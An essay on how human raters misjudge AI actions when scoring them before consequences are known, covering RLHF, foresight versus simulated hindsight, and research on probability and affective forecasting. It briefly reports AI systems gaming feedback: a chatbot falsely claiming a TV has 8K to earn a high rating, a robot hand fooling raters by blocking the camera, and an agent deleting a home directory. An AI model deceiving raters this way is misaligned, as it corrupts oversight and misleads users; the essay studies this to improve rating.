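# Systematic errors when people rate AI actions by imagined consequences

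## What a rater does when the consequences have not happened yet

People who train or supervise AI systems often have to score an action before anyone can know its consequences. The person giving the score, called a *rater*, might be a paid annotator comparing videos or a user clicking "allow". The rater has to imagine the consequences, and any mistake in what they imagine affects the score. Some of these mistakes are random, but others err in the same direction for almost everyone, and psychologists who study prediction have spent decades identifying those directions.

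### Three cases

Suppose a coding agent, a program in which a language model runs commands and edits files on the user's computer, asks permission to delete some files. The user needs to know what will be left on the disk and whether they will miss anything that was deleted, but the request shows only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde, which is also shorthand for the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory instead. Deletions made up 39% of the harmful operations in the reports. Among the reports that showed whether the data was recovered, 40% involved permanent loss of some or all of it.

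Users know that deletion is risky. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 69.2% said they were less likely to allow a deletion than other requests, and 23.4% said they would never allow one. But the practitioners mostly decided by rules of thumb, such as whether the request fitted the task, rather than working through what the agent was about to do. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they had expected. Such rules can fail badly. In an experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, people who saw a conventional approval prompt let through 55% of the unsafe requests.

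In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. The instructions told them to decide only on events they "actually witness in the clip", which was meant to keep them from judging what might happen next. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, the first thing to look for was movement to the right. A clip might end with Hopper moving fast to the right and tipping forward. A rater who follows the instructions would prefer it to a slow, steady hop, but one who imagines Hopper landing on its face a second later might not. Researchers can't tell from the answer alone whether the rater considered what would happen after the clip.

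The last case is a car's planned path. In *WOD-E2E*, a dataset of rare and difficult driving situations, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked trained raters to pick three candidate paths, each covering the next five seconds, and score them from 0 to 10. Every path starts at 10. Raters take off 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 point for needless braking or inefficient driving, and they can take off more when several faults coincide. They can step forward through the scene to see where each path would put the car relative to other road users, which is far more help than the file-deleting user gets. Still, the other road users' movements come from a recording of the real drive. If a candidate path has the car swerve where the real car braked, a cyclist in the recording rides on as before, so the rater has to guess how the cyclist would have reacted to the swerve.

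### From ratings to behaviour

Approving or refusing an action settles only that action, but scores and comparisons can affect many others, because developers use them to train AI systems, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks the method into three steps. Developers first collect people's judgments of a system's outputs. They then fit a *reward model*, a second model that predicts what score a person would give a new output. Finally, they adjust the system so that its outputs get high predicted scores.

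With comparisons, the fitting works backwards from choices to scores. Christiano and colleagues gave each clip a total predicted reward, R, and assumed that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If the two clips have equal total rewards, the model predicts that a rater is equally likely to choose either one. If one total is higher by 1, the predicted chance of choosing that clip is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that about 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the real reward for most of its simulated robot tasks. Across its experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model scored the rest.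 So if raters share a bias, the reward model learns it as part of the task and applies it to behaviour that nobody looked at. Further training can then amplify the bias.

Robotics teams still work this way. *CLIFT* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, used a small set of human comparisons to calibrate its reward model. Developers can also train on human scores without fitting a reward model. Xu and colleagues wrote a formula that gives a new driving path the same score as a rated path close to it, and a lower score as the new path gets farther away. Poutine, a driving model, was trained with that formula directly as its reward.

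### Foresight, hindsight and simulated hindsight

A rater gives a *foresight rating* before the action's consequences are known, and a *hindsight rating* after seeing them. In *simulated hindsight*, the rater scores the action after seeing consequences generated by a *world model*, a program that predicts what happens after an action.

The user with the files gives a foresight rating by clicking "allow". If the same user rates the deletion a month later, once they know whether they needed the files, that is a hindsight rating. For simulated hindsight, a world model would generate a plausible account of that month, and the user would read it before rating the deletion.

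Whether a rating relies on hindsight or foresight depends on the consequence being judged. A rater who watches a gripper close on a cup has seen the grasp but must predict whether the cup will reach the table intact. Most real ratings mix hindsight and foresight in this way.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define the difference formally for a person who takes advice from a chatbot and then acts on it. They start from the position that a chatbot's helpfulness is not a property of its text. It depends on what happens once the person acts. Write U(s) for how well things can be expected to turn out for the person if the world is really in state s. Then

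foresight value = average of U(s), with s drawn from the person's own beliefs;

simulated-hindsight value = average of U(s), with s drawn from the world model.

The formulas differ only in where s comes from. This matters because the person's beliefs depend partly on what the chatbot has just told them. Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution and the chatbot falsely claims that one of the options has it. The shopper now expects an 8K television and will give a high rating at the end of the chat. The world model doesn't need the chat as input. It can use the product data to predict that the shopper will receive a set without 8K, and the shopper can then rate that outcome. The world model may be wrong about many things, but the chatbot gains nothing by making false claims to it.

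### The score an ideal rater would give

Calling a foresight rating mistaken requires a standard to compare it with. The usual standard is the action's expected value, which is found by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by how good or bad it would be, then adding up the results.

Ideal score = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

The probabilities are based on the evidence available at the time, and they sum to 1. The values are those of the person the action affects. Nobody expects raters to do this sum in their heads, and some real scales don't allow for it. For example, the driving raters normally deduct 2 points for an unsafe path, with no separate entry for how likely the collision is. The sum is still useful because it shows where a score can go wrong.

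Suppose an agent asks to delete an old backup. Nine times in ten, nobody will need the backup, and the freed disk space is worth +1. One time in ten, it holds the only copy of something important, and losing it counts as −20. The ideal score for deleting it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1. Keeping it scores 0, so the user should refuse. Here is the ideal score beside the scores of three raters who each make one mistake.

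| Rater | Probability of the harm | Value of the harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 10% | −20 | −1.1 |
| Thinks the harm is rarer than it is | 2% | −20 | +0.58 |
| Thinks the harm is milder than it is | 10% | −5 | +0.4 |
| Never thinks of the harm | (none) | (none) | +1 |

All three mistaken raters allow the deletion, and they don't need to be far off to do so. With the harm at −20, the score turns positive if the rater's probability drops below about 4.8%, and most people would struggle to tell 4% from 10% by feel. With the probability at 10%, the score turns positive if the harm seems milder than −9.

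Never thinking of an outcome has the same effect on the arithmetic as giving it a probability of zero, but it belongs in its own row because the remedy differs. A rater who puts the harm at 2% has considered it, and might change the number after a good question or some data on how often people restore old backups. The rater who scored +1 did not list the lost file. Asking how sure they are will not help, because they could be perfectly calibrated about every outcome they did list.

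The mistakes can also cancel each other out. A rater who puts the harm at 35% and its value at −5 gets 0.65 − 1.75 = −1.1, which is the correct score even though both estimates are wrong. If the worst outcome were a little rarer and more severe, the same habits could lead the rater to approve an action wrongly. A score that looks right on one kind of action is therefore weak evidence that the rater will judge another kind correctly.

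Sometimes raters go wrong before they predict any consequences, because they misunderstand what the system did. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand whose raters saw only a flat image of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of towards the object, and the raters could not tell the difference. The theory paper *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests treating such feedback as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened, in this case a successful grasp, rather than what did happen. In the sum above, this kind of mistake produces wrong probabilities. For example, the user who thinks the tilde is just a file puts the chance of losing their home directory near zero, which is reasonable given that belief.

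### Errors that average out and errors that do not

The standard response to unreliable raters is to hire more of them. How far that helps depends on the kind of error. Write a single rating as

rating = ideal score + b + e,

where b is the part of the error that all the raters share and e is the part that varies from one rating to the next, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with an average of zero. Average n independent ratings and the leftover from e shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The b stays as it was.

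In the backup example, if individual ratings scatter around their own average with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of 100 ratings has a standard error of only 0.3. But if those raters typically estimate the chance of harm at 2%, their average settles near +0.58 when it should be −1.1. Adding raters would only make this wrong average look more precise. An error like b, which leans the same way across raters or cases, is a *systematic error*, while e is *random error*.

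A majority vote reduces independent errors but not shared ones. If three raters each pick the wrong clip 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they all err on the same clips. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), a study of automatic robot evaluation, three annotators compared 200 pairs of videos in each of two settings, and the majority vote became the reference answer. They were unanimous on 78.5% of pairs in one setting and 80% in the other. This agreement suggests that random error was modest, but it can't rule out shared error, because raters who make the same mistake also agree.

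Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. This accounts for slips and inattention, but not for a rater who reliably prefers the wrong clip, and Casper and colleagues warn that mistakes can be correlated across annotators. In a small robotics study, *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared short segments of robot movement, with each segment's total reward displayed above it for reference. In some pairs, most of them still preferred the segment with the lower reward because the higher-reward one looked clumsy or indirect. The paper cites this as a reason to collect human preferences, which is fair if the programmed reward leaves out something people care about. If the programmed reward is the actual goal, this preference is a systematic error that other volunteers would probably make too.

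Psychologists have studied systematic errors in prediction mostly in other settings. The typical participant forecast how an event in their own life would make them feel, or judged a decision another person had made. Hardly any rated an AI system's action. There is some reason to expect the findings to carry over, since raters of AI actions also have to imagine outcomes, judge how likely they are and decide how much they matter. But their job differs in ways that could make the errors larger or smaller. They usually score on behalf of strangers whose tastes they do not know. They may get through several thousand comparisons at a few seconds each, or work from a written list of deductions like the driving raters. In the chatbot case, the system whose advice they are scoring has also shaped their forecast, which does not happen when people predict their own feelings.

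## Errors in judging what will happen

A foresight rating needs a probability for each outcome that matters. Raters can rarely look these up, so they usually picture what will happen. Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, proposed that people then run a mental model of the situation and judge an outcome more probable the more easily the model produces it. This often works, as when someone who knows two people well makes a decent guess at how their first meeting will go. It fails when a likely outcome is hard to picture or an unlikely one is easy to picture.

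To find out what constrains these mental runs, Kahneman and Tversky gave students a story about Mr Jones, who died when a drugged teenager drove a truck into his car at a junction. In one version he had taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had left work at an unusual time. The students completed the sentence "If only..." as his family might have. When the route was unusual, 33 students changed the route and 2 the time. When the time was unusual, 8 changed the route and 16 the time. Nobody wrote that he could have reached the junction two or three seconds earlier, which would also have saved him. The students readily replaced something unusual with something normal, and rarely did the reverse.

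Kahneman and Tversky expected forecasts to favor ordinary events, so a rater who imagines an agent deleting a folder would tend to imagine an ordinary deletion. They also predicted that people would underestimate the likelihood of outcomes that build up slowly, and of outcomes that can happen in many improbable ways. They offered the last two predictions as hypotheses and said that research was lacking. Both errors would matter for software, where a codebase can get slightly harder to maintain with every edit, and a database migration can fail in dozens of rare ways.

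Experiments have also tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a higher chance of victory than those who imagined Ford winning did. Another 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in the win-loss record they predicted. Asking some students to explain the imagined event as well did not add to the effect of imagining it.

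*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012; first published in 1985) describes similar results from other teams. People who imagined being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them, and homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe. In the paper's own experiment, imagining a disease made it seem more likely if the symptoms were easy to picture, but less likely if they were hard to picture. So telling raters to "imagine what could go wrong" might make them less worried about an obscure fault, such as a timing error that corrupts one record in a thousand. Most of the studies were small, often with students as participants, but the main effect turned up with elections, arrests and television subscriptions.

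### Naming an outcome makes it seem likelier

The wording of a question also affects which outcomes a rater pictures. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some *support*, s, meaning the strength of the evidence that the person sees for it. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

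P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If a broad description A has parts A₁ and A₂, then s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂), where s is how strongly the evidence seems to a person to support a description. Listing the parts, which psychologists call *unpacking*, can therefore raise the judged probability of the whole.

Suppose a rater assigns 9 units of support to "the update works" and 1 unit to "something breaks", so the judged probability of breakage is 10%. If the question instead replaces "something breaks" with a failed login, a lost setting and a corrupted file, and the rater assigns 1 unit to each, the judged probability of breakage rises to 3 / (3 + 9) = 25%, although the update is the same.

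Doctors make this error in their own field. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995), 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half were given the same list with three more diagnoses. Because "none of the above" in the short list included those three diagnoses, its probability should have been equal to the combined probability of the three diagnoses and "none of the above" in the long list. On average, the doctors gave 50% with the short list and a combined 69% with the long one. Their average estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

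Forgetting could explain that result, because the longer list may have reminded doctors of appendicitis, but it can't explain the next one. The researchers told 52 experienced physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack, and asked each of them for the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year of leaving, living one to ten years, or living longer than ten. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. When medical students judged only whether the man would survive his hospital stay or die during it, the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. Naming one of two outcomes brings the other to mind, but when there are four, people give too little weight to the three that aren't named.

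An approval prompt that reads "free up disk space" names the intended result but none of the possible harms, so support theory predicts that users will underestimate how likely the harms are. The wording can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with fever and headache to 148 medical students and asked whether they would order a brain scan. 20% said yes when the description mentioned sinusitis as one of many possible diagnoses, and 32% did when it also mentioned four more serious ones.

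### Long plans

If each step of an agent's ten-step plan has a 95% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With twenty steps, it is about 36%. For a ten-step plan to succeed 95% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.5% of the time. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better, but then the rater has to judge how often it will notice them.

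Raters are unlikely to multiply the probabilities of the steps intuitively. Kahneman and Tversky observed informally that a story's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on the number of links. A ten-step plan therefore looks safe if each step looks safe. Extra steps can even make the goal seem more likely if the rater couldn't previously see how the agent would reach it. A detailed plan from a coding agent might reassure a rater for this reason alone.

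The best evidence on how people judge plans comes from studies of people judging their own. The *planning fallacy* is the belief that one's own project will go to plan even though one knows most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked Canadian university students when they would finish various tasks, then recorded when they did.

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average stated confidence |
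|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% | not asked |
| Academic project | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% | 74.1% |
| Task outside university, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% | 69.9% |
| School project, predicted while thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% | 83.5% |
| One-hour computer tutorial | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% | not asked |

The predictions were still informative. For the theses, predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.77, so students who expected to take longer generally did. But about 70% of these students missed the date they had predicted.

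The students who thought aloud showed where the optimism came from. On average, 71% of their remarks were about how they would get the work done, 3% were about what might get in the way, and 7% were about their own past projects, mostly ones that had gone well.

### Which way raters should err

A rater judges someone else's work, and people predict how long others will take differently from how they predict their own time. In their last experiment, Buehler and colleagues had 123 other students predict when the people taking the computer tutorial would finish. Each observer saw one person's deadline and prediction, along with that person's thoughts about the task, their record on past assignments, or both. The people taking the tutorial predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, so they were too optimistic by 1.3 days. The observers predicted 8.5 days, which was too pessimistic by 1.7, and they were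 no more accurate than the people doing the work.

Part of this pessimism came from relying on the record. The people taking the tutorial said they usually finished assignments about a day before the deadline, but they finished the tutorial nearly four days early, so an observer who relied on the record would have predicted too late a finish. Buehler and colleagues expect observers to be too optimistic when a task goes worse than the record suggests. But observers who saw only the person's thoughts were also too pessimistic. They predicted 8.0 days on average, and 59% of them mentioned possible problems, compared with 10% of the people doing the tutorial.

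An AI system's track record goes out of date quickly. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters, human and AI, gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI solved one within months. Raters whose experience comes from last year's agents will probably underrate the chance that this year's agent finishes the job. They may also overrate its safety, because a record of handling a hundred easy requests safely is reassuring but contains no evidence about a hard one.

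Users who approve their own agent's actions are closer to the student with the thesis than to an observer, because they set the task, want it finished, and often have only the agent's plan to go on. Optimism would explain why people approved so many unsafe requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, but so would inattention.

Paid annotators probably lean towards pessimism about whether routine work will succeed, and users towards optimism about their own agents, though this is an extrapolation from findings about students and their deadlines. A developer should check which way the raters lean before correcting for it, because a correction for optimism would make pessimistic raters' predictions less accurate.

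### Changing the question

The simplest change is to ask for the probability of harm separately from the score, so that somebody can compare the estimate with what happens. The estimate may still be inaccurate. The students in the planning studies who stated their confidence were 70% to 84% sure of finishing on time, but about 40% of them did. The wording of the question helps a little. Tversky and Koehler found that when people judge the parts of an outcome separately, their estimates add up to more than their estimate for the whole, and that this excess is smaller for frequencies than for probabilities. "Of 100 requests like this, how many would destroy something the user needs?" is therefore a safer question than "How likely is this to destroy something the user needs?" The heart attack results also support asking about two outcomes that cover every possibility, such as losing needed data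 and not losing it.

Another approach is to start from how similar cases turned out. Forecasters call these cases a *reference class*. The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring what is special about this one. The evidence for this is mixed. Buehler and colleagues split 123 students into three groups and asked them to predict when they would finish the tutorial. One group only made the prediction. Another first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. The last group also recalled this, then worked out when they would finish if they kept to their habits and described how that could happen.

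Recalling the past barely helped. Students who did so predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. Students who had to connect the past to the present task predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% of them finished on time, compared with 29% of those who simply predicted. But the predictions of the students who made the connection missed by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 for those who simply predicted. They were too pessimistic about as often as they were too optimistic.

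The exercise removed most of b, the shared error in the earlier formula, but left e. This helps a developer who averages many independent ratings, because averaging removes e, but a user deciding about one deletion still gets an answer about as far off as before.

The experiment also shows a danger in relying on remembered cases. If the students had assumed that they would finish as close to the deadline as usual, they would have predicted about nine days, which was too pessimistic. A rating screen would do better to show a measured rate, such as how often people restored files that this version of the agent had deleted. Even then, raters may explain the rate away. Students who finished late attributed this to causes they rated as more temporary and more specific to the task than the causes given by students who finished on time. A rater can similarly attribute last month's failures to an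 older model, sometimes correctly.

A checklist of possible failures helps raters who would otherwise not think of a harm. The Stanford doctors gave the originally unlisted diagnoses 19 percentage points more probability when the question named some of them. That experiment didn't establish which group was closer to the truth. In the heart attack case, naming an outcome made estimates less accurate, as each group of physicians gave its outcome a higher probability than the medical literature supported. A checklist of eight rare harms could likewise lead raters to reject harmless actions. Redelmeier and colleagues advise comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail, so a form that lists five ways for an action to fail should describe success in comparable detail. It is safer still to use the list to find the harms that matter and take their probabilities from records.

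In a *premortem*, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, people assume that a plan has already failed and explain why. This should stop them from thinking only about how the work will get done. But Carroll's experiments suggest that imagining a failure makes it seem more likely, whether or not it really is, so premortems are better for finding risks than for estimating them. The thesis students did something similar when they predicted their finishing date if "everything went as poorly as it possibly could". Their average prediction moved from 33.9 days to 48.6, much nearer to the actual average of 55.5. But the average size of their errors hardly changed (23.2 days compared with 22.6), and more than half of the students still finished later than their worst case. The exercise that worked in the tutorial experiment may also have been a mild premortem, because it made students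 describe a slower course of events. Buehler and colleagues couldn't tell whether it worked for that reason or because it linked the predictions to past experience.

Imagining consequences may distort judgment less when people also see a real figure. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes 2021 research in which pairing imagined consequences with facts improved people's sense of pandemic risk. Raters of AI actions could similarly do a premortem, in which they imagine that an action has failed and explain why, and then see the measured failure rate.

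Training is better supported than most of these changes, though the evidence comes from geopolitical forecasting. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a lesson of less than an hour that covered reference classes among other things. Over four years of forecasting tournaments, it improved accuracy by 6% to 11%, measured by the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Those forecasters could see how their predictions turned out, so raters who never learn what followed the actions they scored may gain less.

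Raters should answer every question before they discuss it with each other. The British Psychological Society reports an experiment in which people gave more optimistic time estimates after discussing them in a group. The researchers advised collecting individual forecasts and combining them.

### Machine forecasts

A developer could also show the rater a machine's probability estimate. On general questions about world events, the best machines now forecast about as well as the best people. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, competed with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The choice of bot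 matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a similar result for "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records.

These results are limited evidence of how well forecasters would answer a rater's questions. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters are given the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests, and that 442 had done worse. A forecaster that does well by staying close to the price could not do so when predicting whether a particular user will miss a particular folder, because no market sets a price on that.

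A rater's question is also conditional, because the rater must judge what will happen *if* the agent takes the action. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, the institute's researchers thought AI forecasters were still behind top human forecasters on conditional questions.

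Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a rater, who needs to know what an action would cause. Suppose users mostly let an agent delete its temporary files when a program is already failing. A forecaster would then be right to predict that the program will probably fail if the user allows the deletion, even though the deletion does no damage. The institute is studying such forecasts with the strategy game *Freeciv*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. A developer could test forecasts about software agents in much the same way, by restoring a copy of the disk and running the task with and without the action.

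The agent that proposed an action is often the most convenient forecaster, since it has already inspected the files. But if raters see the agent's forecast before they score, and developers train the agent on those scores, training will favour forecasts that raise the scores, whether or not they are true. The chatbot's false claim about the 8K television earned its high rating this way. Raters are unlikely to ignore such a forecast. In the tutorial experiment, observers knew when each person expected to finish, and their own predictions, made later, still had a correlation of about 0.6 with that person's.

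Raters can limit the influence of the agent's forecast by writing down their own estimate before they see it. Developers can take the forecast from a separate model, reward that model only for accuracy, and keep the ratings out of its training. The forecasting model should also not be a second copy of the agent's model. A copy would not be rewarded for high ratings, but if the agent mistook a tilde for an ordinary file name, the copy probably would too.

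## Errors in judging how good or bad an outcome will be

A rater who gets every probability right still has to put a value on each outcome. For a future outcome, this usually means imagining how the affected person will feel about it. Psychologists call a prediction of future feelings an *affective forecast*. They test these forecasts by asking people how they expect to feel after an event, then asking how they feel once it has happened. Feelings are only part of what makes an outcome good, since someone may want a correct tax return whether or not it makes them happier.

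Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) reports that people predict very accurately whether an event will make someone feel good or bad. They are less accurate about how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. The usual error is to overestimate both, which psychologists call the *impact bias*.

The impact bias changes the values in the sum for the ideal score. Suppose an agent again asks to delete a backup that the user has a 10% chance of needing, but this time the user would lose only an afternoon's work, worth −6. The ideal score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−6) = 0.3, so the user should allow it. A rater who imagines the loss as twice as bad gets −0.3 and refuses. If the same rater also doubled the benefit, the score would be 0.6 and the decision would still be right. So the bias is most harmful when it inflates one outcome more than the others.

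### Why imagined feelings miss

One explanation is *focalism*, in which people think about the event and forget what else will be going on. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) recounts that college football fans overestimated how much a win or loss would affect their happiness, and that the fans who did so also overestimated how much they would think about the game. Students in a university housing lottery expected a good or bad dormitory to make a real difference to their happiness a year later, but it made almost none. Levine and colleagues calculated that the students' predictions were too extreme by about one standard deviation, which is a large error. The students had presumably pictured the building and not the friends and courses they would have wherever they lived.

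People also forget that they adapt. Junior academics expected that failing to get tenure, a permanent post, would upset them for much longer than it did. Levine and colleagues put the gap between predicted and actual feelings in that study at 0.69 standard deviations. Similarly, when a rater imagines a user discovering that a folder is missing, the user will probably rebuild the folder or stop caring much sooner than the rater expects.

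The third mechanism, *projection*, can have the opposite effect. People assume they will later want what they want now. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of shoppers who have just eaten and underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week. Heroin users who have just injected similarly underestimate how much they will crave the drug once deprived of it. A calm annotator may therefore underestimate how much a ten-minute outage matters to someone with a deadline in fifteen minutes, and a user who is furious with a failing program may approve a drastic fix that they would refuse once calm.

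### The dispute over the impact bias

Levine and colleagues suspected that the wording of researchers' questions had produced part of the impact bias. In a typical study, people imagine that their candidate has won an election and answer the question "In general, how happy will you feel?" After the election, researchers ask them how happy they feel in general, without mentioning the election. If people take the first question to be about the election, they predict how happy they will feel about the result but later report how happy they feel overall.

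To test this, the researchers asked students three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. One to three days after the election, they asked some of the students how happy they were in general and the rest how happy they were about the result. The analysis included 394 students. Those asked the general question showed the usual bias. Obama's supporters had overestimated their reaction by 0.48 standard deviations, and John McCain's supporters had overestimated theirs by 1.44. Students asked about the result had predicted their feelings much more accurately. Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted, and McCain's were almost exactly as unhappy as they had predicted.

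The correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.89 for the question about the result and 0.30 for the general one. The 0.89 slightly overstates how well people predict their feelings, because it pools both camps and it is easy to predict that the winner's supporters will like the result more. But another study supported the idea that people misread the question. When 99 students predicted how happy they would feel "in general" after a future election, at least three quarters said they had taken this to mean how they would feel about the election.

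Levine and colleagues combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants. On average, people overestimated how strongly they would feel by 0.80 standard deviations when researchers later asked about their feelings in general, and by 0.37 when researchers later asked about their feelings about the event. When researchers asked immediately after the event, the overestimate was 0.16 for feelings in general and about zero for feelings about the event.

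Wilson and Gilbert, who had done much of the original research, objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis left out contrary studies, misclassified questions, combined conditions designed to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results. Their recalculation raised the 0.37 to 0.53. It also raised the figure for immediate questions about the event from zero to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies. Levine, Lench and colleagues defended their coding in a reply, *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), and pointed out that the general, delayed questions still produced the largest errors.

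The reply also reports an experiment, which is more useful than the argument about coding. People who read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article, and their predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Other people read the whole article. Those who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower. Those who first answered a few questions about how well the article was written averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. The predictions were therefore close to how people felt on finishing the article, but much too high for how they felt about two minutes later.

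Later work hasn't settled the size of the bias. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, sorted the same 84 studies by whether the event was life-changing and found average errors of about 0.70 standard deviations in both groups. Only four of the studies they kept concerned life-changing events. They also counted underestimates and overestimates alike as errors, so their figure is little help in judging which is more common. Patel and Urry (2024), in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, reviewed recent studies and found overestimates, underestimates and accurate forecasts. In their table, most studies of negative feelings report overestimates, while the results for positive feelings are split. If this pattern holds for raters, they will exaggerate harms more reliably than benefits.

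The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general mood, and Wilson and Gilbert don't deny that wording affects the answers. For a rating process, this means that "How upset will the user be about losing this file?" and "How much worse will the user's week be?" are different questions. Raters may well answer the first accurately, but it covers only the moments when the user is thinking about the file. The second also depends on how often those moments come and how long they last. Carlson, Levine and colleagues (2023) found in *Using emotion to guide decisions* that people forecast the frequency and duration of emotion less accurately than its intensity.

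### Right order, wrong level

Elections and tenure decisions are rare, and most outcomes that raters judge are minor, such as a clumsy email or ten wasted minutes. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts about ordinary days in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*. In their first study, 209 people in Australia predicted each evening how they would feel the next day, on scales from 0 to 100. Nine times a day, they reported on their phones how they felt at that moment, and each evening they reported how they had felt overall that day. They also made one forecast for the whole week. The table shows how far the average forecast was above (+) or below (−) the average report.

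| Forecast | Compared with reports in the moment | Compared with looking back |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings tomorrow | +3.3 | +2.1 |
| Negative feelings tomorrow | +5.7 | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Positive feelings next week | +3.3 | −2.2 (not significant) |
| Negative feelings next week | +16.0 | +8.1 |

Moeck and colleagues describe the errors as small, which is fair for forecasts about the next day but less so for the 16-point error in forecasts of the next week's negative feelings. The size of the error also depends on whether forecasts are compared with feelings reported at the time or with later memories. People remembered their days as more unpleasant than they had reported at the time, and their forecasts were closer to the memories, perhaps because people draw on memory for both.

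The averages in the table measure *absolute accuracy*, meaning how close a forecast comes to the actual level. *Relative accuracy* is whether higher forecasts go with higher outcomes. If someone usually feels 50 out of 100, forecasts 80 for a party and then feels 60, the forecast was 20 points too high but correctly predicted that they would feel better than usual.

The participants had modest relative accuracy. When someone forecast a day 10 points more positive than their own average, they later remembered it as about 3 points more positive. Given how much the scores varied, this corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a forecaster with that correlation would put two of their own days in the right order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Forecasts distinguished between people much better than between one person's days, because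 people who generally expected to feel good generally did. Strangely, forecasts for the week had no clear relation to how people remembered the week. Moeck and colleagues suggest that this may be due to a programming error that cut the sample for this comparison to 157, but a smaller sample makes an estimate less certain and doesn't normally pull it to zero.

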